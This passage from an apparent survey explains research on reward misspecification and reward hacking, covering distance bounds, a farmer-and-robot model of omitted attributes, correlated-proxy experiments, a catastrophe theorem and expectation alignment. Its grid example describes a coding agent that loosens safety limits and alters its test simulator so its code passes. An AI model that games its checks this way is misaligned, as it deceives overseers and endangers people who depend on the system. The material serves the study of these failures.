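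Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the proxy's best policy, under conditions on the states and actions used for the comparison. The STARC paper proves upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in the last column of the table. A small distance guarantees that this loss is small. A large distance guarantees that some policy change that does not lower the proxy reward greatly lowers the true reward, though training will not necessarily make that change.

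### Leaving out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an incomplete proxy can do. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's proxy also rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, and once that resource is fully used, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the robot optimizes the proxy as far as it can.

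If the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of them further and use the freed resource to raise its proxy score.

Suppose a farmer cares about crops and soil, each measured on a scale where 0 is ordinary, and the two levels can add up to at most 4. The farmer's utility is

2 − 2^(−crops) − 2^(−soil)

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only crops.

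| Crops | Soil | Farmer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The robot helps at first, because the farmer has few crops and much better soil than they need. After the midpoint, each gain in crops is worth less than the soil quality lost to get it. The farmer ends up no worse off than at the start if soil quality cannot fall below 0, but the result is terrible if it can fall to −4.

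Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that lowering the minimum of an omitted attribute can make the loss arbitrarily large. The main condition is roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like the farmer's are enough when each additional unit uses the same amount of the shared resource. The result also depends on that resource being shared. If the robot could grow crops without using the soil, it would have no reason to harm the soil.

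The first remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect attributes nobody has listed, which is the problem side-effect penalties try to solve. This remedy can also prevent useful trades. In the example, the starting state already uses the whole budget, so a robot that must keep the soil at 4 cannot grow anything.

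The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This is not guaranteed to help if the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to improve the ones in the proxy. The person should reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of the resource. The farmer would reward crops until both levels reach 2, then switch the robot off.

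The revisions work only if the person knows which attributes matter most at each moment, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the revisions. With at least three attributes, combining both remedies can reach the best possible state, but this requires the assumptions of both.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues object that unhackability rules out almost every proxy a designer would use in practice. They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task, and that sets a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. For example, training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward would produce a bad outcome, but nobody would call that reward a proxy.

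One way to define the gap starts with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it fully can lead to a lower true return than the base policy's. For example, average speed correlates with short commuting times in ordinary traffic, but not once the cars the agent controls block the ramp.

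Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on the tomato garden, three of the simulators described earlier, and a language model whose "true" reward came from a larger reward model. The table gives median true rewards over five runs.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, kept close to base policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
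| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

In all four tasks, the policy trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, which counts as hacking. Penalizing the agent for moving away from the base policy prevented this, at least when the penalty strength was chosen to give the highest true reward. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalized agents achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task they achieved only about a ninth, so an agent can avoid hacking and still do much worse than one trained on the true reward.

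The accompanying theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true return over the base policy:

improvement ≥ (J − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

J is the improvement in proxy return and χ² again measures departure from the base policy. Both improvements are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. The worst-case formula from Liu and colleagues, given in the section on lava, sets a tighter limit. With r = 0.6 and J = 1, the two limits are:

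| Departure from base policy, χ² | Limit from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −1.31 | −1.00 |

The same gain in proxy return can guarantee an improvement or allow a large loss, depending on how unusual the agent's behaviour is compared with the base policy's. No guarantee of improvement or limit on the loss applies to behaviour that the base policy never shows. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, in tasks with many steps, limiting only how unusual the agent's actions are cannot generally guarantee an improvement. In the insulin simulator, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time can gradually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

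### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Under the limits described so far, an agent can still do some good with a flawed proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) argues that this stops being true when the agent is capable enough. It considers reward functions that depend only on outcomes. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and an agent that knows how its environment works then maximizes it.

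The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below a threshold set between the results of two kinds of agent. The first acts without any knowledge of its environment or its designer's wishes, and mostly leaves things roughly as they are. The second expertly pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Causing a blackout this way takes considerable skill, and random edits would probably never be accepted.

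The main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · [v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and b is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average probability, over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring it about if it tries, and p is the highest of these averages. The value of p matters because the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one of them is achievable.

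With v = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The paper's own estimate is far larger because it assumes that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula measures how hard it is to pick out any safe outcome, not to describe one in full. For the minimum to reach the paper's figure, safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare.

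The theorem also assumes, unrealistically, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version gives similar outcomes the same reward but still treats each group of outcomes as independent. The paper argues that this helps little, because if one member of a group is out of reach, the similar ones probably are too. How much information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on how well people's judgements generalize across groups, which the paper leaves to later work.

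A third theorem covers agents under weaker optimization pressure. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than an uninformed one, however little information the designer can provide. The proof does not show how to find that level. The results also assume a fixed proxy, so they do not cover an agent that keeps learning what people want as it acts.

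### The user's expectations

All these definitions assume that a true reward exists. *Expectation Alignment* instead starts from what the user expects the agent to do, expressed as limits on how often it visits certain states. For example, the user might expect the agent to reach the goal with a frequency above zero and enter a puddle with a frequency of exactly zero. The user picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour in the world as they imagine it. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates at least one expectation.

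In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user mistakes each switch for the other. No reward function can therefore both look right to the user and lead the agent to the safe state. The paper uses this example to prove its claim that a single true reward may not exist.

This proof depends on the user being able to reward only the pressing of switches, because rewards attach to an action taken in a state and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state. If the user could give a reward of 1 for arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would work however the switches were wired. The example is a good argument against rewarding the supposed means to an end, but a weaker one against the existence of a true reward.

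The practical method works without settling this. The program provisionally treats states that every optimal policy would visit in the user's imagined world as required, and states that none would visit as forbidden. If no policy in the real world can satisfy all of these conditions, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict. A robot using this method would avoid a patch of lava that the user's expected route never crossed, or ask before entering it.

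In tests on five types of gridworld with up to 144 cells, the program needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and violated no expectations. A modified version of inverse reward design violated between about 1 and 6. This is not a fair test of the original method, because the modified version skipped the original's inference about possible rewards and gave high and low rewards to the two provisional sets. The program also had an exact copy of the user's mistaken beliefs and received correct answers to every question.

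*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent's model of the world is wrong. It calls a model exploitable if one policy earns more reward than another under the model but less in reality, so an agent that plans with the model can choose the worse policy despite having the right reward. As with hackability, this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from all stochastic policies. But restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that an imperfect, unexploitable model exists, even under the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy.

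### When nobody knows the true reward

A designer cannot calculate hackability or a proxy's distance from the true reward without knowing the true reward. The distance between two candidate proxies can still be useful. If they are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the true reward, though the calculation does not show which. But two candidates that share a mistake can be close together and both far from the true reward.

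Correlation is easier to estimate because it requires true rewards only for a sample of ordinary behaviour. People could rate a few hundred moments from the base policy's driving, and the designer could compare their ratings with the proxy. Raters would have to judge the reward at each moment, not what they expect to happen next. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r when the true correlation is uncertain, so they train with several values and keep the one that gives the best worst-case return.

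The model of omitted attributes needs less precise information. A farmer who knows that the proxy leaves out the soil, and that crops deplete it, can predict the direction of the error without quantifying either. This works only for omissions the designer can name. Expectations are the easiest to ask people about, since "may I enter this cell?" is a simpler question than what the cell is worth. But choosing the program's questions requires knowing how the user imagines the world, and a large world may require many questions.
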